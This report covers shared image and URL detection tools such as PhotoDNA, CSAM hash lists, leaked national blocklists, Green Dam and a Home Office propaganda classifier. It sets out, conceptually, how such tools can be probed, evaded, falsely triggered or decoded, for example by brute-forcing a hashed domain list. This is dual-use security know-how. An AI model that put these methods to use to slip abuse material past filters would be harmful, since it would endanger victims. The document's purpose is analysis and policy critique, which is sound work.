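# Shared image-detection tools as targets: leaked blocklists, extracted hash functions and the evasion of common classifiers

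## How shared image detection works and what outsiders can learn from it

In shared image detection, many online services use the same software or database to recognise illegal images. Most of it concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but similar schemes exist for terrorist material and intimate pictures published without consent. A few child-protection organisations, police forces and large technology companies make the tools. An operator is any service that runs one, such as a social network, web host or internet provider.

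Once an analyst has judged an image illegal, sharing lets other companies block copies of it without their own staff having to look at it. But all those companies then depend on the same parts, so a leak from one company, or an attack that works against it, may affect the rest. Public discussion tends to confuse three different events. A leaked list reveals something about its entries, and a leaked program reveals how the comparison works. A laboratory attack shows that the tool can be fooled, which is weaker evidence about real services than it sounds. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator, describes several such attacks and adds that there is little evidence on how well any of them would work at scale.

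### One photograph, three tools

Running one picture through all the tools shows their differences best. Hany Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021) uses a harmless photograph of a welder. Farid, a computer scientist, developed PhotoDNA, the best known of these tools, with Microsoft. Suppose an analyst has put the welder photograph on a list of forbidden images.

The oldest method is cryptographic hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. MD5, a common cryptographic method, always produces 32 characters, whatever the file's size. The operator compares the hash of every upload with a list of hashes of images that analysts have already judged illegal. An exact copy of a listed file will match. If the file differs at all, even because a website has resaved it, its hash will bear no resemblance to the original's and won't match. The method therefore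 produces almost no false alarms but a great many misses. Cryptographers no longer consider MD5 or SHA-1, another common method, secure, but as Farid notes, people still use both for plain matching.

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Farid builds up to a usable one from a deliberately bad one: take the average red, green and blue in the whole image. The welder comes out as (92, 88, 73). A resized copy might come out as (91, 88, 73), and a picture of a sunflower as (155, 153, 17). Treat each triple as a point in space and measure the straight line between them. The copy lies at a distance of 1 from the welder and the sunflower at about 106. The matching rule is then to flag an upload *y* if, for some image *x* on the list,

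d(H(x), H(y)) ≤ t

where H is the hash function, d the distance between two hashes and t the threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. With t = 5 the tool flags the copy and leaves the sunflower alone. With t = 110 it flags both.

Average colour is too crude for real use because many unrelated pictures share the same averages. Farid's better version divides the picture into 36 blocks and measures how sharply the brightness changes within each. On that measure, the most distorted copy of the welder was 0.52 from the original, and the nearer of two unrelated pictures was 0.60 from it. A threshold between those figures sorts a dozen pictures perfectly, but the gap is narrow, and among billions of pictures some will fall on the wrong side of any threshold. Ofcom knows of no perceptual hash function that avoids both false matches and missed copies.

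Even a flawless perceptual hash could only match images, not identify what they show. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two similar photographs of different hamburgers might. A newly taken photograph will not be on any hash list, even if earlier photographs of the same person are.

The third kind of tool, the classifier, addresses that gap. A classifier is a model trained on many examples to score what an image shows, even if nobody has catalogued that image. A classifier for welding would give the new photograph a high score. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes how classifiers pick out unfamiliar images, specialist staff confirm them, and the confirmed images then join the hash set. Image generators have made the need for classifiers more pressing, because newly generated pictures are not on any list. Brooks (2026), in *Expanding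 our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, reported that over 30 days Google's classifiers had tagged roughly 50,000 files as likely AI-generated, about 6% of the files they analysed.

Classifiers are weaker than hash lists when an image's legality depends on a fact that is not visible in it, most often the exact age of an older teenager. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that compiles one of the main hash lists, relies on police intelligence about identified victims to settle such cases, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. A match to a listed hash draws on that human finding, which a classifier cannot reproduce from pixels alone.

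### The threshold and the volume

Raising t catches more altered copies but also matches more innocent pictures, and no setting avoids this trade-off. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured it in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, using a copy of PhotoDNA on about 200,000 celebrity portraits. At the stricter of two thresholds recommended by earlier researchers, the tool wrongly matched one pair of different pictures and missed 24.1% of the pairs that should have matched. At the looser threshold, it wrongly matched 32 pairs and missed 17.8%. The miss rates may be slightly too high, since the pairs that "should" match include people in nearly the same pose as well as plain copies. Portraits also seem to be unusually hard, since the researchers found no false matches on photographs without people. Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold it applies.

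Even a low rate of false matches produces many wrong flags at high volume. An operator that checks a billion images a day raises 1,000 wrong flags a day at one false match per million images, and 100,000 at one per 10,000, a rate that Farid calls untenable for a large platform. Doubling the length of the list also roughly doubles the false matches, because the tool compares each upload with every entry.

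How much wrong flags matter depends on how many of the scanned images are illegal. In 2015 The Next Web reported Microsoft's estimate that people uploaded 1.8 billion images a day, of which about 720,000, or one in 2,500, were illegal. A tool that caught all of those and wrongly flagged one image per million would raise 1,800 wrong flags a day, or one for every 400 right ones. On a family photo service where one image in ten million is illegal, the same tool with the same threshold would raise ten wrong flags for every right one. An error rate that suits one operator may therefore be unusable for another, and a supplier that sets a single threshold for everyone can't account for that difference.

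Most suppliers therefore treat a match as a reason to look. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a technical survey, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026)

 recommends manual review of possible matches, because of accidental collisions and deliberate attacks. Google's *tools for partners* describes a classifier that returns only a priority for human review, and the partner company must decide for itself what the image is.

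### Who makes the tools and who receives them

In the United States the central body is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives companies' reports of suspected abuse images and passes them to the police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that 78 companies had chosen to receive its list of 12.1 million hashes by the end of 2025. NCMEC analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding it to the list. This work is worthwhile because the same images recur. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025 were unique, and pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

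The IWF launched its list in August 2015 with Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo. By the end of 2025 the list held 3,224,085 hashes, and 54 member organisations subscribed to it that year. The IWF also exchanges data with the Child Abuse Image Database, which British police use in investigations, so social networks and police may use the same entry.

Microsoft supplies the matching method, PhotoDNA. It began sharing PhotoDNA in 2009 as software that companies install on their own machines, and now offers qualified organisations a free hosted version, the *PhotoDNA Cloud Service*. Google scans its own services, lends its classifier and a video-matching tool to approved partners, and provides hashes and a matching service to NCMEC.

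The number of recipients is likely to grow. Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom's rules of November 2026 will, if Parliament approves them, require large platforms to look for CSAM that has never been catalogued in content that users share publicly. Hash lists alone cannot detect uncatalogued material.

### Where the tool sits

What an outsider can learn depends heavily on whose computer runs the tool. Security researchers call access black-box when a person can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and white-box when the person holds the program or model itself. Usage varies in borderline cases. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran leaked PhotoDNA code on their own machines, but they call their experiments black-box because the inner steps remained undisclosed. For an operator, this is much closer to white-box access, since nobody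 can limit or observe the trials.

When detection runs on an operator's own server, an ordinary user has at most black-box access, which means uploading an image and seeing whether it stays up. The service is then an oracle, meaning anything that reveals, input by input, whether a tool would detect an image. Using it is slow and dangerous for an offender, because a failed trial with a real abuse image can lead to a police report. Ofcom notes research suggesting that operators can often detect such probing on a server. The installed software is a separate risk because insiders can reach it. The Next Web counted more than 70 companies and organisations with PhotoDNA on their premises in 2015, and some employees or contractors at each had access to the program.

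A hosted service reduces the number of copies of the program and the list because the supplier keeps both. The operator sends in images or hashes and receives an answer. In 2025 the IWF began testing Image Intercept, a hosted service for small companies. IWF's *How We Work With Companies* records more than 12.5 million checks and over 16,000 confirmed matches by the end of that year. Customers of such a service have a better oracle than the public does, especially if the answer is a graded score, which is one reason for suppliers to vet them. For video, Google has partners run the fingerprinting program themselves, but the database stays with YouTube.

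The third place to check images is the user's own device, before it encrypts or uploads them. This is called client-side scanning, and it is attractive because a server cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages. However, every user must receive the program, including offenders. Farid, who favours detection in encrypted services, names reverse engineering as the drawback of this arrangement. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the design of an on-device tool cannot stay secret.

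### Four harms of exposure

Evasion is the harm people usually have in mind, in which someone alters an illegal image so that the tool misses it but viewers still see the same content. A leaked program makes this easier because the attacker can test images privately instead of risking detection on a live service. The attacker does not also need the blocklist, so protecting the list does little to prevent evasion.

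Exposed tools can also be used to check whether a given image is on the list. An offender who can do this learns which images investigators already know about. This requires the list itself, or at least access to a system that checks images against it. Someone who has only the program can compute an image's fingerprint but has nothing to compare it with.

Crafted false matches are the opposite of evasion. The attacker alters a harmless image so that the tool flags it, then sends it to a victim or uploads it in bulk. To do this, the attacker must know at least one listed hash or have a listed image. A human reviewer will usually see at once that the picture is harmless, so the likelier damage is wasted reviewing time, unless the operator suspends accounts before a person reviews the image.

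The last harm, hash inversion, affects the people in the pictures. It means reconstructing some of an image's content from its perceptual hash. Organisations share hashes instead of images on the understanding that nobody can do this, and Microsoft's *How does PhotoDNA technology work?* describes a PhotoDNA hash as "not reversible". Ofcom says that nobody can recover the original file in full, but that researchers have produced candidate images that resemble it, so some of the content may leak. If this also holds for abuse images, a stolen hash list is itself sensitive material about victims.

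### Why sharing changes the economics

Suppose an attacker must spend *c* to find a working attack and gains *v* from each operator where it succeeds. If *n* operators each use a different tool, the attacker must spend *c* on each one, so an attack is worthwhile only if *v* is greater than *c*. If they all use the same tool, the attacker spends *c* once and gains *n* × *v*, so *v* only has to be greater than *c*/*n*. With 78 operators, that threshold is 1/78 of what it would be if each used a different tool. The attacker can also give the attack away to people who lack the technical skill to find one themselves.

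This simple model overstates the danger in some respects. Operators that share a tool may set different thresholds, subscribe to different lists or add their own classifiers, so an attack that works against one may not work against the others. Defenders also pool their money. A small web host could not afford analysts to review millions of images three times over, and without a shared tool it would realistically have none. The danger depends on whether sharing raises *c* by as much as it raises the prize.

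Shared tools are also harder to repair than private ones, which helps attackers because an attack may keep working for a long time. A company can replace its own private filter if it finds a flaw, but a flaw in a shared hash function forces every operator to change software and the list-keepers to rebuild their lists, because hashes made with one function don't work with another. Ofcom knew of no way to convert a database from one function to another without the original images, which are expensive to keep and illegal for many bodies to hold. The IWF does hold images, and its *Our Dynamic Lists* describes letting safety-technology firms generate their own hashes from them in a secure environment, so it is at least possible to make new hashes there.

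### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

There is a reasonable argument for keeping everything about these systems secret. Ofcom advises that a perceptual hashing system is safer if outsiders don't know the hash function, its settings or the database, because many published attacks depend on knowing the function or the database. Farid withholds the algorithmic details of proprietary tools for the same reason.

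Cryptographers have long objected to this way of thinking. In 1883 the linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should need protection. Many people handle a system, so its design will eventually leak, and a design that outsiders have never examined probably contains mistakes its owners have not noticed.

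Dozens of companies hold image-detection software, and secrecy has hidden its errors from the public as well as its method. Officials repeated a false-match rate for PhotoDNA of one in 50 billion, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could find no published method behind the figure and needed leaked code to test it. In 2019, Meta instead published its own hash function, PDQ, for anyone to inspect.

But a detector can't safely publish its algorithm the way a cipher can. A cipher's security depends entirely on its key, and a nearly correct guess at the key gives an attacker no useful information. A perceptual hash has to produce similar hashes for similar images, so an attacker who has the function can measure how far each attempt has moved the result. There is also no obvious key to keep secret. A designer could mix a secret number into the hash, but whoever computes the hash needs that number,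 so computing it on a user's device would give the user access to the number. Changing the number would mean recomputing the list.

Secrecy therefore helps protect a detector, mainly by delaying attackers, but it is unsafe as the only defence. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider it an open question whether a perceptual hash can be designed to resist even black-box attacks. They consider it much harder to resist an attacker who has the full design.

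## Secret lists of blocked web addresses that became public

Years before the IWF began sharing image hashes, hotlines and police forces were sending internet providers secret lists of web addresses to block. Many of the sites were abroad, where the police could not easily shut them down. Keeping these lists secret mattered more than it does for image hashes, because anyone who reads a leaked address can try to visit it, while a hash doesn't show where to find the image.

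### Cleanfeed

In June 2004 the British provider BT switched on Cleanfeed, a filter that blocked its customers from visiting addresses in the Internet Watch Foundation's database. A year later *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Richard Clayton, showed that any customer could use the filter to find out which addresses were in that database. Clayton showed this without ever seeing the list.

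Cleanfeed worked in two stages because inspecting every page request would have taken a lot of expensive equipment. The first stage checked only the IP address of the machine that a customer was contacting. If that machine hosted anything on the IWF list, the first stage diverted the traffic to the second, which compared the full page address with the list and returned a "page unavailable" error if it matched. BT apparently stored the second stage's copy of the list as hashes so that nobody could simply read it. But customers could tell from the network's replies whether the first stage was diverting their traffic, and therefore whether a given machine hosted something on the list.

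Clayton checked 256 neighbouring addresses at a Russian hosting company and found that BT diverted traffic for 17 of them. A public directory listed 91 websites at nine of those addresses and none at the other eight. He did not visit the sites, since that could have been a crime, so the experiment does not show how many carried illegal images. Some may have been innocent sites that shared a machine with a listed one. On a dial-up line Clayton could test up to 98 addresses a second, enough to cover all 8.3 million Russian addresses in about a day for less than £15.

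A few days after Clayton presented the paper, the company Brightview announced that its own two-stage filter had the same flaw and that it had fixed the problem with a small change of settings. Clayton found that a slightly different test still worked. He concluded that an operator could make this kind of probing harder but could not rule it out, and that the easiest defence was to watch for customers who did it and disconnect them.

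The law also made it difficult for honest people to look for further faults. A researcher who got past the filter would have downloaded illegal images. Clayton sought permission to add a harmless test site to the IWF list, which would have made such experiments legal, but did not get it. He pointed out that this left only offenders running the tests, and they were unlikely to publish their results.

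### Finland, Denmark and Thailand

A Finnish law that took effect in 2007 allowed the police to keep a secret list of foreign CSAM sites and send it to internet providers. Using the list was voluntary, though the government hinted that it would become compulsory if providers didn't adopt it. Matti Nikki, an activist, reconstructed much of the list by trying addresses he found linked elsewhere and noting which ones his provider blocked.

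People who went through Nikki's list of more than 1,000 addresses counted no more than 10 actual CSAM sites and about 30 borderline ones, according to EDRi's *ENDitorial* (2008). EDRi is a network of European digital-rights groups, and the Finnish member that wrote the article was campaigning against the law. Most of the other entries were legal pornography, but the list also included a violin shop in Japan and a memorial to a Thai princess. In a 2008 conference abstract, Kai Kimppa put the full list at about 1,700 entries, of which at least 1,000, or more than half, seemed to be legal in Finland. Nikki had therefore probably missed several hundred entries. CSAM sites may be harder to find through links than ordinary pornography, so the full list may have been more accurate than his.

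In February 2008 the police added Nikki's website to the list. They also questioned him on suspicion of aiding the distribution of CSAM, and declined to justify individual entries. A Helsinki court ruled in 2011 that the police could not put a domestic site on the list. EDRi's *Finland* (2011) reported that Nikki had by then found nearly a thousand blocked domains, and that he had left about a dozen that seemed to hold illegal material out of what he published. The Supreme Administrative Court ended the case in August 2013 by siding with the police, according to Reason's *OK To Censor Anti-Censorship Website, Says Finnish Court*. EDRi's *The Finnish Supreme court rules on blocking anti-censorship site* (2013) says the judges held that protecting children outweighed free speech in this case, and treated the site as one that linked to foreign CSAM. That is hard to reconcile with EDRi's earlier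 report that Nikki had withheld the domains that seemed illegal.

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, was less careful and posted the complete Danish list on 23 December 2008. EDRi's *Lists of allegedly illegal websites always leak* (2009) puts it at 3,863 addresses. *Secret Censorship in Denmark* (York, 2008) reports that many led to dead sites and several to pornography that did not seem to involve children. Others led to real CSAM. When Wikinews asked about the criminal implications, WikiLeaks replied that prosecuting it would be "politically untenable" because it had servers in many countries. That may have been true, but it doesn't address whether the list would help offenders.

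A few days earlier WikiLeaks had released a Thai list of 1,203 sites. *Over 1,203 Sites Blocked in Thailand* (York, 2008) reported that the Thai ministry had marked every entry as an insult to the king, not as CSAM, and that more than 860 were YouTube videos. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, used the list as his main example of why secret lists go wrong. He said that Thailand had originally presented its system as a measure against child pornography, according to Boing Boing (2009).

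On 1 March 2012 a Danish police officer accidentally copied about 8,000 legitimate domains, including Google and Facebook, into the folder used to update the country's blocklist, which internet providers installed automatically. Two small providers happened to run their daily update first, and their customers saw a warning about child pornography when they tried to search the web. Staff at one of them alerted the police before the larger providers received the file. EDRi's *Google and Facebook blocked by the Danish child pornography filter* (2012) attributes the larger providers' escape to luck.

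### Australia

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) supplied its blacklist to companies that made optional filters for home computers. By 2009 the communications minister, Stephen Conroy, wanted every internet provider to apply it. That March, ACMA blacklisted the WikiLeaks page that carried the Danish list, as Index on Censorship's *Australia censors Wikileaks page* (2009) reported. WikiLeaks then published what it said was ACMA's own list.

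Conroy denied that the published list was genuine. According to iTnews' *Doubts expressed over ACMA blacklist leak*, it had 2,395 addresses and the official list for the same date had 1,061, although he conceded that some addresses appeared on both. One of the shared entries seems to have been a dental practice in Queensland. Its manager said ACMA had confirmed the listing, according to Gelineau's *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern* (2009). Hackers had redirected the practice's visitors to an adult site more than a year before, and the address remained listed after the problem ended. ACMA told another business on the published list, a school-canteen consultancy, that it was not on the official one, but the owner was not sure whether to believe this because she could not check. A week later Conroy admitted that at least one site had been wrongly blocked, according to Associated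 Press' *Australia says Web blacklist combats child porn* (2009).

WikiLeaks soon posted a newer list, dated 18 March 2009, and an explanation of where such lists could be found. The news site Crikey said a technically competent person could read one inside the free trial version of an approved home filter. Crikey had not tried this but cited reports that it worked. The filter's maker quickly released a version without the flaw. If the reports are right, nobody had to break into ACMA to get the list. ACMA had been sending weekly updates to filter makers for two years, and at least one maker had passed a readable copy on to the public. The maker may also have added its own entries, which would explain why the leaked list was more than twice as long as the official one, but no one established that.

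### Germany's hashed list

The German authorities distributed their list as hashes instead of readable addresses, which should have kept the addresses from becoming public. The list came from the Federal Department for Media Harmful to Young Persons (BPjM), which kept an index of books, films, games and websites that it considered unsuitable for minors. The public parts of the index covered physical media. Two further parts, C and D, consisted mostly of web addresses and were secret so that nobody could use them to find the material, as the German parliament's research service explains (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Zugang zu den nicht öffentlichen Teilen der Liste jugendgefährdender Medien*, 2021). Part C covered material that sites could lawfully offer only to verified adults. Part D covered material that the BPjM judged to be criminal, which included CSAM but also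 incitement to hatred and the glorification of violence. The index was therefore much broader than the Finnish and Danish lists were meant to be.

The BPjM produced a file called the BPjM-Modul from the foreign entries in parts C and D, for use in filters that people could choose to turn on. Google, Yahoo and other search companies had also agreed to keep listed addresses out of their German results. The parliamentary briefing describes optional filters and a voluntary code, although the technology site Motherboard wrote that the government required search engines and router makers to block the sites.

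In July 2013 a court in Cologne refused a request to see the secret parts of the BPjM's list. It reasoned that once the BPjM released the information, it might reach children, whatever the applicant intended. A year later an anonymous person published roughly 3,000 of the addresses in plain text. (Motherboard gives the figure both as nearly 3,000 and as around 3,700.) The leaker had logged in to a home router that contained the filter and copied the file.

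In *Interview with BPjM-Leaker*, the leaker told the German news site Netzpolitik that extracting the file and working out how the BPjM had hashed the addresses took two evenings. The leaker then spent several months, though not many hours, gathering large collections of domain names to check against the file. The leaker said that first-semester computer science homework is usually more difficult.

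### Why hashing hid so little

Nobody can run a cryptographic hash backwards to recover the input. But an attacker who can list every plausible input has no need to. The attacker hashes each candidate and checks whether the result is in the file. Suppose there are 300 million candidate domains, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second, which is well within reach of a graphics card running MD5. The whole search takes

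300,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.3 seconds.

This is why the leaker's time went on collecting domain names and not on computation.

Kyle Drake, who founded Neocities, the web host where the list appeared, partly blamed the BPjM's use of MD5 and SHA-1, which are old and weak hash functions. A newer one would have made little difference, because there are so few domains to try. The best-known weakness of MD5 is that people can construct two different files with the same hash, and that doesn't help anyone decode a blocklist.

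A deliberately slow hash would have helped somewhat. If each calculation took a tenth of a second, one processor core would need about 347 days to get through 300 million domains. But an attacker who rented a thousand cores would finish in a little over eight hours, and the router would have to do the same slow calculation whenever its owner opened a new site. Password databases mix a different random value into each entry, so an attacker has to repeat the search for each one. For 3,000 entries, this would lengthen the search from 0.3 seconds to 15 minutes, but the router would have to calculate 3,000 hashes to check one address. Addresses of individual pages are safer than domains because no directory lists every page on the web.

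There are far too many possible images to hash them all. Even a grid of 8 by 8 squares, each either black or white, has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the same computer would need about 585 years to hash them. A photograph has vastly more. Someone with a stolen list of cryptographic image hashes therefore can't decode it by trying every possible picture, and can only check particular images against it, as the leaker did with domains. This makes the list mainly useful to people who already have the material, unlike a leaked address list, which helps people find it.

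### Whether publication gives offenders a directory

The main argument against publishing address lists is that they make the blocked content easier to find. The legal commentator McIntyre (2009) argued in *Danish censorship list leaked* that any blocklist will inevitably leak and then have this effect. Clayton had made a similar point about Cleanfeed. Site names are often misleading, but an offender who can test which sites are blocked can go straight to the ones that IWF analysts have confirmed. This is an argument against publishing a list, but also against compiling one and giving it to many companies.

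Germany's Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM) threatened Netzpolitik with a criminal complaint for linking to the list, and Netzpolitik removed the link. Netzpolitik's *BPjM-Leak* reports that the KJM also wrote to Neocities that the list contained CSAM and that all the addresses were illegal under German law. The claim about illegality needs qualifying, since adults may lawfully see Part C material behind an age check. Drake and the leaker took the addresses down while Drake sought legal advice, but by then other sites had copies.

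The leaker argued that the BPjM had in effect already published the list by distributing it in a form anyone could decode, and that people could now see how absurd some entries were. Netzpolitik found many dead sites on it and others that did not seem to belong. The leaker had tried to visit and sort all 3,000 entries but soon gave up, and did not know of any that contained CSAM. The leaker promised to report any that turned up to the site's host and to replace the address with its hash.

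This defence is only partly convincing. Replacing the addresses with hashes would have protected very little, as the leaker had just shown. A motivated offender could have decoded the file, but that took some skill and several months of collecting names, whereas anyone can read a plain list. Nikki handled this better in Finland by withholding the entries that seemed illegal and publishing the rest, which was enough to show that the police were blocking the wrong sites.

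The strongest evidence comes from Denmark, and it supports both sides. In 2010 the campaign group AK Zensur examined 167 domains blocked in Denmark and Sweden, according to EDRi's 2012 article. Only three contained CSAM, but two of them were on the list that WikiLeaks had published in 2008. Unless the sites had gone offline in between, readers could have used that list to find live abuse material for well over a year. However, the police had known about both sites for at least as long, and AK Zensur got all three taken down by sending a few emails to the hosting companies. The leak was harmful because the sites were still online, but without it outsiders could not have discovered how long the police had left them up.

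Even when the list was secret, the people who ran such sites could find out whether Denmark had blocked them by trying to open their own pages through a Danish provider. EDRi argued that blocking sites without removing them therefore gave criminals an early warning.

### A copyright list exposed the same way

The latest German case concerns copyright rather than CSAM. The Clearingstelle Urheberrecht im Internet (CUII) is a private body that copyright holders and internet providers set up in 2021 to decide which piracy sites the providers should block. Its member providers serve more than 85% of the German market, according to Lina's *Exposing the CUII* (2024). The CUII publishes its decisions but blacks out the domains.

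In 2024 a 17-year-old student revived an abandoned website that had collected blocked domains from volunteers, and automated the work with software that tested domains against the big providers and recorded which ones blocked each domain and when. Meanwhile, a friend obtained the CUII's actual list of 284 domains and subdomains. The two have not disclosed how. The list was therefore exposed partly by a leak and partly by inferring its contents from the providers' responses. The second method is harder to stop because any customer can repeat the tests every day, whereas a leaked copy goes out of date.

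By August 2024 the student's site listed 122 domains, and 41 of them no longer led to pirated material, according to TorrentFreak's *Homebrew Transparency Portal Reveals Needlessly Blocked ‘Pirate’ Sites*. Some had expired and others were for sale. The CUII's code of conduct requires copyright holders to keep checking blocked sites and to report any that no longer qualify. The CUII said it had already told providers to unblock several of the domains, but providers lifted most of the 41 blocks only after the press reported them, leaving two in place.

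## Image filters supplied or required by governments in China, Britain and South Korea

A list of web addresses covers only sites somebody has already found, not copies posted elsewhere, so three governments have backed software that examines the pictures or videos themselves. China ordered computer makers to put one program on every new PC. Britain paid for another and offered it to small video sites. South Korea requires its larger online services to compare uploads with a state database.

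### Green Dam

In 2009 the Chinese government ordered that every PC sold in the country from 1 July include a filter called Green Dam Youth Escort. Its stated purpose was to protect children from harmful material. OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*, a bulletin from an academic project on internet censorship, pointed out that the filter could also block political and religious content. The Chinese company Jinhui Computer System Engineering developed the program, which anyone could download free. According to a press release summarised by CircleID (2009), it had been downloaded more than 3 million times since the end of March and installed on nearly 518,000 school computers.

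Green Dam was free to download, which gave outsiders white-box access before the deadline. In *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) of the University of Michigan described what they found in less than 12 hours of testing.

Green Dam's image filter reportedly flagged any picture with a large area of skin tones, except for close-ups of faces, since an ordinary portrait is mostly skin. The developers used OpenCV, a free image-recognition library, to recognise faces, and one of Green Dam's files was identical to OpenCV's standard face-detection file except that the licence text was missing. A rule based on colour can't distinguish a nude from a swimmer, and its results depend on which shades the programmer counted as skin. The filter's error rate is not known, because Wolchok and colleagues concentrated on the program's security and did not measure it.

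Green Dam also blocked words and web addresses, using blacklists stored on the user's disk. The developers had scrambled the files by a method that used no key, so anyone who worked out the method could read them. The Michigan team did so and found obscenities alongside political phrases, including references to Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Several of the address lists seemed to come from CyberSitter, an American home filter. A configuration file still contained CyberSitter's download addresses, and the developers had shipped a CyberSitter news bulletin from 2004, probably by accident. The supplier had given every customer a readable copy of the lists, so no leak was needed, as with the Australian home filter whose free trial reportedly exposed ACMA's blacklist.

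More seriously, a programming error in the part of Green Dam that checked web addresses allowed any website a user visited to take control of the computer. Green Dam also fetched list updates over an unencrypted connection, so its makers, or somebody impersonating their server, could have used an update to install malicious software. Neither flaw helped anyone get forbidden pictures past the filter, but both endangered the people it was supposed to protect, and every new PC in China would have had the same flaws if the order had gone ahead. Global Voices reported that Chinese users who pooled their test results online found that the filter had no effect in Firefox. The Michigan team thought websites could exploit the address-checking error through almost any browser, so Firefox users may still have been at risk.

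On about 13 June, Jinhui replaced the download with a repaired version, without announcing it or changing the version number. Jinhui did not send the repair through the program's update mechanism, so people who already had Green Dam would have had to download it again. Within just over an hour, Wolchok and colleagues found another security hole in the repaired version that again let any website take over the computer.

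Jinhui could change the blacklists more easily than the program itself. Within about a day of the Michigan report, it issued an update that switched off the CyberSitter lists and blocked a website with instructions for resetting Green Dam's password. The update reached only users who clicked a button or had turned on automatic updates, and it left the program on existing machines open to attack.

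The government postponed the order on 30 June, a day before it was due to take effect. Li, Chan and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software*, write that the plan was "suddenly shelved" in the face of intense international media attention. Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems* attributes the postponement to the bugs and widespread protests. It is unclear which mattered most to the government, but the security holes at least gave it a reason to wait that was unrelated to censorship.

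Outsiders can still learn how a filter works when it stays on a company's own servers, though they have far less to study. Tencent never distributed the image filter for its Chinese chat app, WeChat. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, studied it by sending images and seeing which ones got through. *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) found two methods on Moments, WeChat's feed for sharing posts with friends. One read any text in a picture, and the other checked whether the picture looked similar to any on a blacklist. *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) found that WeChat also kept an index of MD5 hashes so that it could filter private chats in real time. WeChat later analysed images that escaped this check and compared them with ones it had already censored, according to the University of Toronto's *Citizen Lab research outlines how WeChat uses high-tech algorithms to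 censor images*. People who sent pictures were therefore helping to build the blacklist without knowing it. Although the researchers did not obtain the program or the full blacklist, they worked out how the filter made its decisions and suggested ways around the Moments version.

### The Home Office classifier

On 13 February 2018 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, announced a classifier built to detect Islamic State propaganda videos. The London company ASI Data Science developed it with the ministry, and the government paid £600,000 for it, according to Flood (2018).

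The case for a shared tool was strong. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* reports that Islamic State supporters used more than 400 online platforms in 2017, including 145 that they first used in the second half of the year. Large companies had built their own detection systems, but many smaller ones could not afford to. Supporters spread a third of all links to the group's propaganda within an hour of its release, so the ministry wanted platforms to check videos during upload. ASI had trained its classifier on the sound and pictures of more than 1,000 Islamic State videos, and it might recognise even a video released ten minutes earlier if it resembled older ones.

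The Home Office said that the classifier detected 94% of the group's propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy". Accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are right, but that reading hardly works here. A tool that misses 6% of Islamic State videos will be wrong more than 0.005% of the time if those videos make up more than one in 1,200 of the test, even if it never flags anything else. The ministry's own example, in which 50 out of a million randomly chosen videos would need human review, suggests that it meant specificity. This is the share of innocent videos that a tool correctly leaves alone. The number of wrong flags per million innocent videos is then

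1,000,000 × (1 − 0.99995) = 50.

For a small site this is very manageable. A site that receives 10,000 innocent videos a day would get one wrong flag every two days, and a single employee could check them. Whether most flags are right depends on how common the propaganda is. If *p* is the share of uploads that come from Islamic State, right flags outnumber wrong ones only when

0.94 × *p* > 0.00005 × (1 − *p*),

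which works out at about one upload in 19,000. A site that the group's supporters had adopted might well exceed that. On an ordinary video site most flags would be wrong, although there would be few of them.

The published evidence for these figures is thin. If the true rate of wrong flags were 50 per million, a test on 20,000 innocent videos would produce one wrong flag on average. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, a tester would need to run roughly 60,000 innocent videos with no wrong flags. The Home Office did not say how many videos it had used, or whether the Islamic State videos in the test were separate from those in the training set. It also gave no result for videos altered to get past the classifier, as a determined propagandist would try to do.

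It also did not release the model, the training videos or the test data, so nobody outside could check the claims. It promised to share the methodology with smaller companies rather than with the public. Withholding the details prevents propagandists from testing material against their own copy of the model, but only as long as every recipient keeps the details secret.

It is unclear what those companies were to receive. The Home Office described a tool that any platform could add to its upload process, but "methodology" suggests instructions for making one. The difference matters for security because an attack on one site's version might not work on versions that other sites had trained themselves. But a site that could not afford to develop a detector may not have been able to do much with a description of one.

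Amber Rudd, the Home Secretary, was visiting San Francisco that week to discuss the classifier with technology companies. The announcement named Vimeo, Telegra.ph and pCloud as small companies that needed support, not as customers. It is unclear whether any platform ever used the classifier. Rudd told the BBC that the government might make it compulsory, Flood reported. Britain has since created a general legal power to require detection tools, but not a duty to use this one. The classifier would have needed regular retraining as the group's videos changed, and the Home Office did not announce who would do or pay for this.

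### South Korea's compulsory comparison

South Korea made a shared filter compulsory and kept it in use. Parliament amended the Telecommunications Business Act in 2020 after the Nth Room case, in which offenders blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos and sold access to the videos in chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram. The main duties applied in full from 10 December 2021.

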